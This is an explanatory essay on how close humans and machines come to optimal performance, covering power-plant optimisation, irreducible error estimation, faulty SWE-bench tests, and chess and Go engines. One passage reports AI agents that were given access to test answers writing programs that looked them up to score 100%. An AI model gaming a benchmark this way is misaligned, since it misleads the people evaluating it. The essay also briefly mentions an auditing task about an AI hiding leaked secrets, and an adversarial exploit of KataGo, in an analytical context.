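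Engineers already know how to get much more energy from uranium. Breeder reactors convert the more common uranium-238 into plutonium, which they can split, and the first one generated electricity in 1951. Few countries have built them, partly because they cost more than ordinary reactors, uranium has been cheap, and plutonium can be used in weapons. People can remain far from an optimum because getting closer isn't worth the cost or the risk. A more intelligent machine would face the same costs unless it found a cheaper design.

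### Running power plants with machine learning

Most machine-learning work on power plants has tried to choose better settings for existing equipment. A coal-fired unit has dozens of valves, fans and other controls, and the best settings change with the coal, the weather and the demand for electricity. Operators rely heavily on experience, so a program might find better settings.

Zhan and colleagues built a program, DeepThermal, to advise operators at four coal plants in China. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to choose actions that earn a high score. Such programs usually learn by trial and error, but bad settings could damage a real plant, so DeepThermal learned from one to two years of sensor records:

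1. A neural network learned from the records to predict how the plant would respond to a change in its controls.
2. A second program practised on both the records and these predictions. Its score gave 80% of the weight to efficiency and 20% to reducing nitrogen oxides, which are air pollutants, with separate penalties for breaking safety limits.
3. The system discarded predictions that changed a lot when the inputs changed slightly, and lowered the score for settings unlike any in the records.
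4. In the control room, a screen showed the recommended settings next to the current ones, and the operators made the changes.

The team tested DeepThermal by comparing a plant's efficiency before and after operators began following its advice. Each test lasted one to about two hours. In six tests at two plants, each test's largest gain in combustion efficiency ranged from 0.31 to 0.65 percentage points, with an average of about 0.5. In the best test, efficiency rose from 93.34% to 93.99%, which removed about a tenth of the remaining loss.

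These tests, which the developers ran themselves, are weak evidence of a lasting gain. They included no comparison period in which operators carried on as usual, so changes in the coal or the equipment could explain part of the difference. Efficiency also varies by chance, so reporting the largest gain within a test makes the result look better than an average over the whole test would.

The reported gain was larger in a longer trial. From 2019 to 2023, a team with funding from the US Department of Energy developed a system that automatically adjusted the controls of a coal-fired unit. Taber International's *Deployment of Dynamic Neural Network Optimization to Minimize Heat Rate During Ramping* reports that the plant used about 2% less fuel per kilowatt-hour with the system than without optimization. The project also installed new sensors in the boiler and added other predictive controls,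 so the neural networks may account for only part of the gain. The company that supplied the software platform was on the team and has since sold similar systems to other plants.

NETL's *Clean Coal Power Initiative Project Ends in Success* (2008), a news release from a US government energy laboratory, reports similar gains from a four-year project at the 1,800-megawatt Baldwin coal plant in Illinois. Optimization software improved the plant's fuel efficiency by 0.7% and cut its nitrogen oxide emissions by 12% to 14%. AI improved greatly between 2008 and the later trials, but the reported savings stayed between about 0.5% and 2%. The trials differ too much in their equipment and methods to show a trend, but small gains would be expected if the plants were already close to the best their equipment could do.

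Gas plants may have slightly more to gain. Ashraf and colleagues trained neural networks on 577 fifteen-minute averages, about six days of operation, from their 1,180-megawatt plant. They then searched for the settings that the networks predicted would be most efficient at a given output. An unrestricted search proposed combinations of settings that the plant did not normally use, where the networks' predictions could not be trusted, so the team limited the search to combinations close to those in the records.

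With this restriction, they estimated an average gain of 0.76 percentage points over the plant's recorded operation at the same output. They checked the estimate against the records instead of running the plant on the new settings. The networks' typical error in predicting efficiency was about 0.3 points, a sizeable fraction of the gain. Because of the restriction, the method mostly helps a plant repeat its own best performance. The plant's efficiency varied between 53.6% and 59.5% during those six days, partly because its output changed, so running it consistently well could matter more than finding settings nobody has tried.

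Few plants let AI control them in real time. *Domain-Informed Operation Excellence of Gas Turbine System with Machine Learning* (Ashraf, Keshavarzzadeh and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to a shortage of detailed plant data, the difficulty of explaining a neural network's choices, and the risk that the network will recommend settings that break operating limits or physical laws. *Data-driven Bi-level Optimization of Thermal Power Systems with embedded Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) still presents its method as an aid to a plant's existing controls.

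### What one per cent is worth

A small gain in efficiency can save a large plant a lot of fuel. Zhan and colleagues calculate that raising the combustion efficiency of a 600-megawatt coal unit by 0.5% saves more than 4,000 tons of coal a year.

The money saved depends on the price of fuel. Suppose a coal plant the size of Baldwin runs at three-quarters of its capacity on average, and its heat rate, the fuel energy it uses per unit of electricity, is 10,000 British thermal units (Btu) per kilowatt-hour, an efficiency of about 34%. It would use 118 trillion Btu of coal a year, which would cost about $177 million to $237 million at $1.50 to $2 per million Btu, an older price range from Power Magazine. Saving 1% would be worth about $2 million a year.

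On the same assumptions, Baldwin's 0.7% improvement would save $1.2 million to $1.7 million. NETL expected the software to save the plant $7.2 million to $8.1 million a year, so most of the benefit probably came from elsewhere. The plant could generate 1.5% more electricity because it was available more often, and it used 15% to 20% less ammonia to clean its exhaust. Software can therefore be valuable to a plant's owner even when there is almost no room to improve the plant's fuel use.

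Raising efficiency by one percentage point saves a larger share of fuel at a less efficient plant. Going from 93% to 94% saves 1.1% of a boiler's fuel, while going from 56.6% to 57.6% saves 1.7% of a gas plant's. Ashraf and colleagues estimate that gains like theirs at gas plants worldwide would avoid about 26 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. That assumes a result from one modern plant applies to plants of different ages and designs. The Baldwin project's final report, *Demontration of Integrated Optimization Software at the Baldwin Energy Complex*, cautions against assuming this, because the gain from optimization is specific to each generating unit and nobody can know it in advance.

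## Guessing from random evidence, where even the best player often fails

A perfect player never has to lose at checkers but often fails at tasks where the evidence is partly random, so a low score on such a task can be close to the optimum. Machine-learning researchers call the rate of these unavoidable failures the irreducible error, or Bayes error. They can calculate it exactly for a simple enough game, but they have to estimate it for tasks such as labelling photographs, and their estimates can be badly wrong.

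### A game with four buttons

In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) had people and language models play a guessing game with four buttons. Each press shows red or green. One button shows red 90% of the time, and the other three show red half the time. The player presses one button per round for 2 to 15 rounds, and up to three buttons, chosen at random, are unavailable in any round. The player then names the button that favours red, and only this final answer counts.

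A version with a single press is simple enough to work out by hand. The player presses the biased button a quarter of the time, so the chance of seeing red is

0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.6.

If the light is red, the chance that the player pressed the biased button is 0.225/0.6 = 37.5%, so it is best to name that button. If the light is green, that chance falls to 0.025/0.4 = 6.25%. Each of the other three buttons then has a 31.25% chance of being the biased one, and it is best to name any of them. The best possible success rate is therefore

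0.6 × 0.375 + 0.4 × 0.3125 = 35%,

compared with 25% for a player who guesses without looking. A perfect player is wrong 65% of the time. More intelligence would not help, because one coloured light is all the evidence there is.

More presses provide more evidence, which raises the optimum:

| Presses | Best possible success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 35.0% |
| 2 | 41.7% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 74.4% |
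| 15 | 83.4% |

The best player's error is irreducible only for a given amount of evidence. A person or machine that could press a button a thousand times would almost always be right.

### Calculating the optimum

Guiomar and colleagues found the optimum for longer games by dynamic programming, which works backward from the end of the game, as minimax does in tic-tac-toe. The order of the lights does not matter, so the calculation only needs to track eight counts, the number of reds and greens from each of the four buttons. Games of up to 15 presses have 490,314 possible sets of counts.

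When no presses remain, the player should name the button most likely to be biased, and the chance of success is the probability that this button is biased. When one press remains, the program takes each available button and averages the chances of success after a red light and after a green light, weighted by how likely each colour is. The best button to press is the one with the highest average. The program then averages over the combinations of buttons that might be available and moves back another round. The full calculation takes a few seconds on one processor core.

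It gives an average optimum of 67.8% over games of 2 to 15 presses. A player can achieve this with the simple strategy of always pressing the available button that is most likely to be biased. The strategy is optimal for the probabilities in this game, but when Guiomar and colleagues varied the settings, it sometimes fell short of the optimum, by up to 0.23 percentage points.

### How close people came

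Fifty people took part in a one-hour competition, and 46 of them finished all 100 games, for a total of 4,600. They named the right button about 61% of the time. The share of the span from guessing to perfect play that they covered was therefore

(61 − 25) / (67.8 − 25) = 84%.

People failed in 39% of games and a perfect player would fail in about 32%, so more than four-fifths of their failures were unavoidable.

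To find out where people lost the rest, Guiomar and colleagues kept each person's presses but calculated the score they would have got with the best final answer, given the lights they had seen. This score was only 1.5 points below the optimum, which is what people lost by choosing the wrong buttons to press. Their actual score was another 5.8 points lower, which is what they lost by drawing the wrong conclusion. A person who chose the buttons but used a short program to identify the biased one would therefore succeed about 66% of the time, almost as often as a perfect player.

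People might also have done better with more time. A hundred games in an hour leaves 36 seconds for each, including up to 15 presses.

Individual scores ranged from about 37% to 77%, and most were between 55% and 67%. The top score can exceed the 67.8% optimum through luck, because the optimum is an average over many games. A perfect player who played only 100 games would score 77% or more about 3% of the time, so one such score among 46 participants is not surprising. The lowest score is too low to be bad luck alone, since someone with a true success rate of 61% would almost never score 37%.

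A hundred games are too few to show how close the best individuals came to the optimum. Measuring one person's success rate with a standard error of one percentage point would take about 2,200 games. It would be quicker to check how often the person chose the button the evidence favoured, whether or not it was the right one.

### Language models with and without extended reasoning

Guiomar and colleagues tested eight language models at low and high reasoning effort. At high effort, the models generate much more text before answering. Each pair of figures in this table lists the low-effort figure first. The models' success rates are 68% minus the two losses.

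| Player | Points lost in choosing presses | Points lost in the final answer | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 | 5.8 | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.4 → 4.6 | 22.8 → 2.2 | 38% → 61% |
| GPT-5 | 7.3 → 6.4 | 15.6 → 1.9 | 45% → 60% |
| GPT-5 mini | 7.9 → 4.1 | 11.4 → 1.2 | 49% → 63% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 7.6 → 4.8 | 8.8 → 2.5 | 52% → 61% |

Extended reasoning brought these models to about the human level, mostly by improving their final answers. On average across all eight models, it reduced the loss in the final answer by 10.9 points and the loss in choosing presses by 3.0. Grok 3 mini hardly needed extended reasoning, because it lost only 1.7 points in its final answers at low effort.

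In one 15-press game, button A had shown three reds and one green, C had shown five reds and two greens, and B and D had each shown one of each. At low reasoning effort, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b considered only that C had shown red twice, and named C. At high effort, it counted every light and correctly named A.

A red light is 1.8 times as likely from the biased button as from another (0.9/0.5), and a green light is only a fifth as likely (0.1/0.5), so one green outweighs two reds. Multiplying these ratios for each button gives A a 44% chance of being the biased one, C 29%, and B and D 14% each. A was the best answer, but a perfect player who chose it after seeing the same lights would still have a 56% chance of being wrong.

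The model chose A because it had the largest proportion of reds, which is not always a sound method. A button with one red in one press has a higher proportion than a button with nine reds in ten presses, but the second is far more likely to be biased.

Every model was worse than people at choosing which buttons to press, although the difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro at high effort was small enough to be due to chance. Lack of computation does not explain the gap, since gpt-oss-20b at high effort generated about 8,000 to 12,000 tokens (pieces of text) for each press, compared with about 2,000 to 5,000 for the final answer. Centaur, a model trained to imitate people using records of their behaviour in experiments, did little better than guessing.

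The models date from 2025, and newer ones may choose their presses better. But even a perfect model could beat the people in this study by only about seven percentage points.

### Estimating the limit for real tasks

The optimum in the button game can be calculated because the designers chose the probabilities, but nobody knows the corresponding probabilities for a task like reading handwritten digits. On MNIST, a standard collection of digit images, a neural network had an error rate of 0.21% by 2013. Some of the digits it misread may be too badly written for anyone to identify, but the error rate does not show how many. *Learning to Benchmark* (2019) describes a way to estimate the lowest possible error from the images and their labels, and suggests that developers stop training a network once its error is close to that estimate.

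Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, proposed a simpler method that does not use the images at all. Suppose 50 people look at a blurry photograph, and 45 say it shows an animal while five say it shows an object. If those proportions are the true probabilities, the best guess is "animal", and it will be wrong 10% of the time. The irreducible error for a whole collection is the average of this figure over all the photographs:

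average of min(*p*, 1 − *p*),

where *p* is the proportion of people who say "animal". In tests on artificial data with a known answer, this was more accurate than several earlier methods, including one that used the images.

The method needs several labels for each photograph. With only one, the smaller proportion is always zero, so the estimate is zero however hard the task is. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, proved that too few labels make the estimate too low on average. They also showed that, for one well-known collection, about 50 labels per photograph are enough to keep this error to at most 0.28 percentage points, whereas the earlier proof had allowed for up to 56.

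The method also assumes that the people labelling the data face the same task as the machine, with the same correct answers. Ishida and colleagues found a case where this was false. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs 32 pixels wide, and sorted its ten categories into two groups, such as animals and artefacts. The Vision Transformer, a neural network, made fewer errors than the estimated minimum, which should be impossible.

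Ishida and colleagues first suspected that the network had adapted too closely to the test images, so they tried a new set. It made more errors on these but still fewer than the estimate. They eventually attributed this to the official labels, which came from the search terms used to find the original, full-size photographs. The people whose disagreement produced the estimate had seen only shrunken versions, which are harder to recognize. When the network was scored against those people's answers instead, its error was about equal to the estimate or slightly higher.

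The network may therefore have been close to the optimum for predicting what a person would say about a shrunken photograph. Identifying what the photograph shows is a different task, and its optimum was higher than the estimate implied. If researchers had accepted the estimate as a limit on this second task, they would have ruled out a result the network had already achieved.

On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of clothing, the lowest possible error was estimated at 3.48%, and an ordinary network's error was 3.85% when scored against people's answers. If the estimate is right, about nine in ten of the network's errors were unavoidable.

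Ishida and colleagues also applied the method to acceptance decisions at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They converted reviewers' average scores into probabilities of acceptance and estimated an irreducible error of 6.8% to 9.6%, depending on the year. The estimate assumes that the final decision is random once the average score is known. Someone who also read the reviews might predict the decisions better, just as a player with more presses does better in the button game.

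### Correcting and testing the estimates

Ushio and colleagues developed a correction for labels that give the wrong probabilities. It requires only that the labels rank the items correctly, from least to most likely to belong to a category, and that each item has one answer from the official key. The procedure has three steps:

1. Sort the items by the proportion of people who chose the category.
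2. Replace these proportions with the probabilities that best fit the official answers, without letting the probability fall at any point in the ranking.
3. Average the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*, as before.

Estimates of the irreducible error from the uncorrected labels were far too high on both CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, and the correction gave much more plausible figures. But the method of correction matters. Suppose half of the items belong to each of two categories and a perfect classifier could tell them all apart. Giving every item a probability of 50% would match the overall frequencies exactly, but the estimated irreducible error would be 50% instead of zero.

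Researchers cannot check an estimate for a real task against the true optimum, because nobody knows it. They can instead change the optimum by a known amount and see whether the estimate follows. If they flip a random 10% of the labels in a two-category task, an irreducible error of *e* becomes

0.1 + 0.8*e*.

An irreducible error of 2% should therefore rise to 11.6%, and one of 5% to 14%. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, extended this test to other measures of performance, which are more useful when one category is rare. For example, if only one patient in 100 has a disease, a program that declares everyone healthy has an error rate of 1% but misses every case.

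Another approach is to invent tasks that look realistic but have known probabilities. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses programs to generate short reports about imaginary papers, companies and AI workers. In one task, an auditor has to judge whether an AI worker leaked a secret letter by hiding it in a file name, where the letter can also appear by chance. The irreducible error is 1.9% if the auditor knows the secret letter, but 14.5% if the auditor knows only a range of up to eight letters that contains it.

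Dai and colleagues used their other two tasks to test estimators that compare each item with the most similar ones. Even with 4,000 examples, the estimators often overestimated the irreducible error. An overestimate makes a machine look closer to the optimum than it is, so developers might stop improving it too soon.

Dai and colleagues also found programs that scored better than the optimum. When they gave AI agents access to the test answers, some wrote programs that looked up the answers and scored 100%. They then scored each choice by its true probability of being right, which removes the effect of both luck and copied answers. By this measure, the agents' average was below the optimum.

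Different methods of estimating irreducible error can lead to opposite conclusions about the same classifier. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) compares estimates for identifying emotions in text. Depending on the method, the estimated irreducible error ranged from 38% to 103% of the classifier's error. The lowest estimate implies that most of the classifier's errors are avoidable, and the highest implies that it has already passed the limit. The paper claims only that at least about 33% of the error is irreducible. For irony and offensive language, it attributes much of the disagreement between labellers to careless or inconsistent labelling, which a better classifier need not reproduce.

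### False ceilings from faulty answer keys

A faulty answer key can stop scores from rising even when the task has no irreducible error. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of programming ability, gives a model 500 real problems from public Python projects. The model must write a fix from a description of the problem and the existing code, and hidden automated tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) notes that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and asks whether the remaining failures came from the models or the test.

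To find out, OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems:

| Fault | Share of audited problems |
|---|---|
| Tests require details that a correct fix does not need | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features that the description does not mention | 18.8% |
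| Other faults | 5.1% |

In one problem, the tests look for a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the description. A programmer who solves the problem but calls the function something else will fail. In another problem, the original programmers fixed three faults at once, and the tests check all three, but the description mentions only one.

About 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full set, are faulty. If nobody could pass them and every other problem were sound, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%. The best score of 80.9% would then look very close to the optimum, although the limit would come from faulty tests, not the difficulty of programming. Unlike the optimum in the button game, which is fixed unless the game changes, this limit can be raised by correcting the tests.

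The 83.6% is only a rough figure because OpenAI chose problems that its own model had trouble solving, so the rate of faults among the other 362 is probably different. Faults are also easy to miss. When OpenAI assembled the set in 2024, three experts independently reviewed each problem to remove ones like these. The research institute Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

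A model can also exceed a false ceiling if its training data included the answers. The problems and their solutions are public, and OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce details of some of them from memory. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. One required a setting called "edit_only" that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the setting from the project's release notes. The 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the rise in the best score over the previous six months.

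## Chess and Go, where the best possible play is unknown

Nobody knows what result perfect play achieves from the start of chess or Go, because there are too many positions to search. Chess has roughly 5 × 10⁴⁴ positions and Go on a full-sized board has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰, compared with about 5 × 10²⁰ in checkers. The rules of both games are as clear as those of checkers. *Chess AI* (Maharaj, Polson and Turk, 2021) quotes the mathematician John von Neumann's remark that in theory chess must have "a right procedure in any position".

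For most of the history of chess and Go, people could only guess how close their champions were to perfect play. Machines have since shown that the champions were a long way from it, although nobody knows exactly how far.

### What an Elo rating predicts

Chess players measure their strength with Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. The difference between two players' ratings predicts the average score per game, counting a win as one point and a draw as half. If one player's rating is *d* points higher, that player's expected score is

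1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

| Rating gap | Expected score of the stronger player |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |
| 800 | 99% |

After each game, both players' ratings change in proportion to the difference between their actual and expected scores. For top players, the international chess federation (FIDE) multiplies this difference by 10, so they gain about 0.9 points for beating an opponent rated 400 points lower and drop about 9.1 for losing.

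A rating gap does not predict how many games will be draws. A player who scores 64% over 100 games could have 64 wins and 36 losses, or 28 wins and 72 draws. A rating also does not measure distance from perfect play. Adding 500 points to every player's rating would leave every prediction the same, so a rating is meaningful only relative to other ratings from the same pool of players.

### The gap between the best human and the best program

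Magnus Carlsen of Norway led FIDE's December 2026 rating list with 2804. He was the only player above 2800, according to Sportal.bg's *Каруана отново е номер 2 в света, преднината на Карлсен е нищожна* (2026).

Stockfish, a free program developed by volunteers, is at or near the top of most lists of chess programs, or engines. Its rating depends on the list. Computer Chess Index (2026), SCCT (2026) and CCRL (2026) rate engines at ordinary chess. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) also rates them at two variants. Fischer random chess shuffles the pieces behind the pawns identically for both sides. Chess324 leaves the kings and rooks in place and shuffles the other pieces separately for each side.

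| List | Game | Version of Stockfish | Rating | Lead over Carlsen | Carlsen's expected points in 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer Chess Index | Ordinary chess | 18 | 3665 | 861 | 7.0 |
| CCRL | Ordinary chess, fast games | 17.1 | 3792 | 988 | 3.4 |
| SCCT | Ordinary chess | 18 | 3803 | 999 | 3.2 |
| Banks | Chess324 | 18 | 3829 | 1,025 | 2.7 |
| Banks | Fischer random chess | 18 | 4093 | 1,289 | 0.6 |

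The last two columns are only rough guides, because people and engines earn their ratings against separate pools of opponents. Few games connect the two pools, since serious matches between champions and engines largely stopped in the 2000s, once the engines were winning easily. Each rating list also sets its own general level, which is one reason the same version of Stockfish can have ratings more than 400 points apart on different lists.

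Still, Stockfish's rating is far above Carlsen's on every list. Grace put the difference between the best and worst human players at about 2,000 points, so Stockfish's lead over Carlsen may be about half of Carlsen's lead over the weakest players.

Chess computers kept improving for years after they passed the human champion in 1997. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, Grace wrote that the best engine had reached a rating of 3558 on a Swedish list by July 2020, and that she knew of no particular upper bound. Stockfish's highest rating in the Computer Chess Index rose 221 points between November 2016 and September 2020, from 3309 to 3530, but only another 135 by January 2026.

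This slowdown could mean that engines are approaching perfect play, but the size of each improvement depends on how people test it. Stockfish's developers reported a gain of up to 46 points for version 18 over version 17, while SCCT found a difference of three. For version 19, which appeared by September 2026, the developers reported a gain of up to 44 points over version 18. They also said that it won more than three times as many game pairs as it lost against version 18. In a game pair, the programs play the same opening twice and swap sides. Even if most single games end in draws, this result shows that version 18 was not playing perfectly.

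### Estimating the rating of a perfect player

Grace suggested that someone might be able to work out from theory alone how high chess ratings could go before play became perfect. Showing that a limit exists is easy, but getting a useful figure for it is harder.

Suppose that chess is a draw with perfect play and that a player who picks moves at random faces a perfect opponent. To draw, the random player must avoid losing mistakes for the whole game, which might last 40 moves. If half of the legal moves at each turn keep the draw, the chance of this is one in 2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. By the Elo formula, the perfect player would then be rated about 4,900 points above the random player. If only one move in 35 keeps the draw, the gap is about 24,800 points. Nobody knows the true proportion, which varies between positions, so this calculation gives little idea of how far above Carlsen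 a perfect player would be rated.

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist, starts from the strongest engines instead. In his University at Buffalo class notes, *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), he calls a strategy "top-class" if its expected score is at least 25% against every possible opponent. A 25% score corresponds to a rating gap of 191 points, which he rounds to 200. So if Stockfish 17 is top-class, no player can be rated more than 200 points above it. Regan concludes that perfect play would be rated no higher than the 3800s, and takes 3500 to 4000 as a reasonable range.

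He thinks it plausible that the best engines are top-class if they have a couple of hours for a game and vary their moves a little. Without that variation, an opponent who knew exactly how an engine would play could steer towards positions it misplays.

But nobody has tested an engine against a perfect player, so the 25% is a guess. If chess is a draw, nobody can beat a perfect player, so scoring 25% would mean drawing half the games and losing the rest. If Stockfish scored only 10%, a perfect player could be up to 382 points above it, and if it scored 1%, up to 798 points.

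Another approach is to measure how accurately people of different ratings play, then extend the trend to perfect accuracy. Regan and Haworth developed ways to rate players by comparing their moves with an engine's analysis. Regan's notes try this with two measures, and neither gives a reliable answer:

- The first is how often a player chooses the engine's favourite move. The trend reaches 100% at a rating above 5000. However, leading engines agree with one another on the best move only about 75% of the time, and the rating at which the trend reaches 75% is within Regan's range of 3500 to 4000.
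- The second is how much a player's moves worsen the position on average, according to the engine. For games from the second half of 2024, a straight-line trend reached zero error at 3193, which is lower than the ratings of engines that already existed.

The strength of the analysis explains the second result. To save time, Regan ran his engine in a limited mode, with a rating of roughly 3100 to 3200. A player who matched that engine perfectly would appear to make no mistakes but would still lose to a stronger engine. Regan warns that estimates above 3100 from these data need support from other evidence.

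### What draws among engines suggest

If chess is a draw, two perfect players will always draw, so some people have estimated a perfect player's rating from how often engines draw. Friedel (2026) argues in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* that ratings have a ceiling of about 4000, because a strong enough player could steer any game to a draw. He gives no calculation for this, and much of his article consists of answers from ChatGPT. A reader replied that around 2010 he had estimated 3800 by projecting how draws increased with ratings and thinking time, and that 3700 might now be more accurate. Another amateur projected that draws would reach 100% at about 5200.

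On the Fischer random list, 16 programs have ratings above 4000 and the highest is 4101, so a literal ceiling of 4000 is too low for that list. Friedel could still be right that there must be a ceiling, but the number depends on the list and the starting positions.

Strong engines often draw. In *Diary STC rating list* (Schröder, 2026), a January 2026 version of Stockfish played 27,000 fast games against other engines. It won 33%, drew 62% and lost 5%, for an average score of 64%. SCCT's leading engines drew 73% of their games.

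In TCEC, the best-known engine championship, draws have instead become less common, falling from 64 in the 100-game final of 2023 to 36 in 2026, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* (2026). The drop comes from the choice of openings, not from weaker engines. The organisers choose openings that favour one side, since balanced ones would produce too many draws, and each engine plays both sides. The ballot in championship checkers serves a similar purpose.

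Correspondence chess shows how well people can play with computer help, since players can take days over each move and the main international federation lets them use engines. In recent world championship finals, roughly 90% or more of games have been draws. These players may have almost no room to improve at avoiding losses from the normal starting position. But as with Tinsley's record, counting losses may understate their mistakes, because opponents with similar engines could miss the same ones.

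An unaided person is much further from the optimum on the same measure. If chess is a draw, the most anyone can expect against a perfect player is half a point per game, or 500 points in 1,000 games. Even the list most favourable to Carlsen predicts that he would score only seven points in 1,000 games against Stockfish. Tinsley, by contrast, scored slightly more than half the points against Chinook in 1992.

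### Winning from a position that should be lost

Perfect play also has no single rating, because two perfect players could have different ratings. They would draw with each other, but one might choose drawing moves that are easy to answer, while the other might set traps and beat more of the weaker players. The same can happen in tic-tac-toe when one perfect player opens in a corner and another in the centre.

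In a game at odds, the stronger side starts without one of its pieces. Stockfish plays poorly without its queen because it generally chooses moves on the assumption that its opponent will find the best reply, and club players have beaten it at these odds. Developers have since adapted another engine, Leela Chess Zero, to play at odds against opponents who make human mistakes.

In March 2025, grandmaster Larry Kaufman estimated that even Carlsen would lose a match to this program if it started each game without a knight. He thought perhaps the world's five best players of fast chess could win if it started without a rook. These estimates are for games of about five minutes per player, and people would do better with more time.

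A chess player who starts a knight down will almost certainly lose against perfect play, so a machine that wins such games must be winning because its opponents make mistakes. A machine could therefore do better against people than the result it can guarantee against any opponent.

### Endgames, where people miss a known optimum

The endgame tables that Anderson and colleagues used to judge human moves covered positions with up to six pieces, counting the kings. Computers build such tables in order, so that a capture or a pawn's promotion always leads to a table they have already finished. In 2012, programmers completed the tables for every seven-piece ending, which cover more than 400 trillion positions. Each extra piece multiplies the number of positions by about a hundred. Although a game starts with 32 pieces, people have so far computed only some of the eight-piece endings.

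People can fall short of the optimum even in an ending that experts think they understand.

In the 1970s, Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, built a table for chess endings with a king and queen against a king and rook. Textbooks treated this ending as a win for the queen, and masters expected the win to be fairly easy. Thompson's program could defend perfectly by always choosing the move that delayed defeat longest.

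Walter Browne, a grandmaster who had won the US championship several times, bet that he could beat it. According to the usual account, he started from one of the hardest positions, in which perfect play wins the rook or forces checkmate within 31 moves. A player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, so Browne had 19 moves to spare, but he failed. He studied the ending for a couple of weeks, then tried again from another difficult position and captured the rook on his 50th move, the last one allowed.

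Browne knew that the position was a win, but not how to win it against the best defence. The program often moved its rook away from its king, which human defenders had learned to avoid, so the usual winning methods did not work. Two games are too few to show how often grandmasters would fail, but Browne's second attempt shows that practice can bring a player closer to optimal play once a machine has demonstrated it.

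Other endings are far too hard for a person to learn this way. In one seven-piece position, the stronger side needs 549 moves to force checkmate against the best defence.

Engines can miss wins too when no table covers the position. Maharaj and colleagues tested two engines on Plaskett's Puzzle, a composed ending in which White can force checkmate in 15 moves. Several grandmasters failed to solve it when Jim Plaskett showed it to them at a tournament in 1987, but the former world champion Mikhail Tal solved it.

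Stockfish 14 took about 24 minutes to find the checkmate in a corrected version of the puzzle. Leela examined 60 million positions without finding it, because it spent 92.5% of its search on a different first move. Once the researchers gave it the correct first move, it found the rest after 5.5 million positions. These results show that an engine can be far stronger than any person over whole games and still miss a win that a person has found. The test dates from 2021, and newer versions may do better.

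### How Go professionals misjudged perfect play

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Black moves first, and White receives about seven points in compensation. When one player is much stronger, the weaker player takes Black and places several stones before the game begins. Each extra stone is worth about 14 points, more than the margin in many professional games.

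Professionals used to discuss how many handicap stones they would need against the "god of Go", an imaginary perfect player. The usual answer was two or three, or perhaps four if their life depended on the game. Most of these answers are anecdotes, often undated, so they show what professionals commonly believed but not how many believed it. Some champions were more modest. Hideyuki Fujisawa, one of the leading Japanese players of the 20th century, reportedly said that if the god of Go knew 100 things, he himself knew six or seven.

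In March 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. At the end of that year, a new version began playing online under the name Master and won all 60 of its games against leading professionals. Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, lost to it and wrote that computers had shown humans to be wrong after thousands of years of improving their tactics. In the common English translation, he added that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". He lost all three games of an official match against AlphaGo in May 2017, and said afterwards that it had become like a god of Go.

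Professionals have since played other programs with a handicap:

| Date | Player and program | Extra stones for the human | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | Ke Jie and Fine Art | Two | The program won |
| December 2019 | Lee Sedol and HanDol | Two | One win each |
| December 2019 | Lee Sedol and HanDol | None | The program won |

Players' informal estimates of the handicap the best professionals now need against KataGo, a free program that runs on a home computer, range from about two to four stones. The games in the table are too few to establish a fair handicap.

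Existing programs may already be able to give professionals roughly the handicap that professionals once thought they would need against a perfect player. If so, the old estimate was probably too low, because a perfect player could give at least as large a handicap, but nobody knows by how much. Ke Jie also came to believe that people had misunderstood the game, which could be true even if the estimate was only slightly wrong. Professionals have adopted opening moves that they used to consider bad, after seeing programs win with them.

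Yudkowsky (2016) suggested in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* that professionals might underestimate a stronger player because people judge a position largely by how much territory each side appears to have. AlphaGo chose moves to increase its chance of winning by any margin, even half a point, so it had no reason to build a large lead. Professionals could therefore see a game as close when Lee had little chance left. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo might be able to win even if it gave Lee a one-stone handicap.

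Yudkowsky wrote this after the second game and posted it during the third. Lee then won the fourth game after AlphaGo played some obviously bad moves, and Yudkowsky added a note that this partly invalidated his argument. He concluded that AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs".

Later programs had serious weaknesses too. In 2022, researchers trained a program to exploit weaknesses in KataGo. It learned to win by surrounding a ring of KataGo's stones, a danger that KataGo often failed to respond to in time. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo. So the programs that give professionals handicaps are some way from perfect play, which is further evidence that the old estimate was too low.

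### A story about a player who sees nothing left to learn

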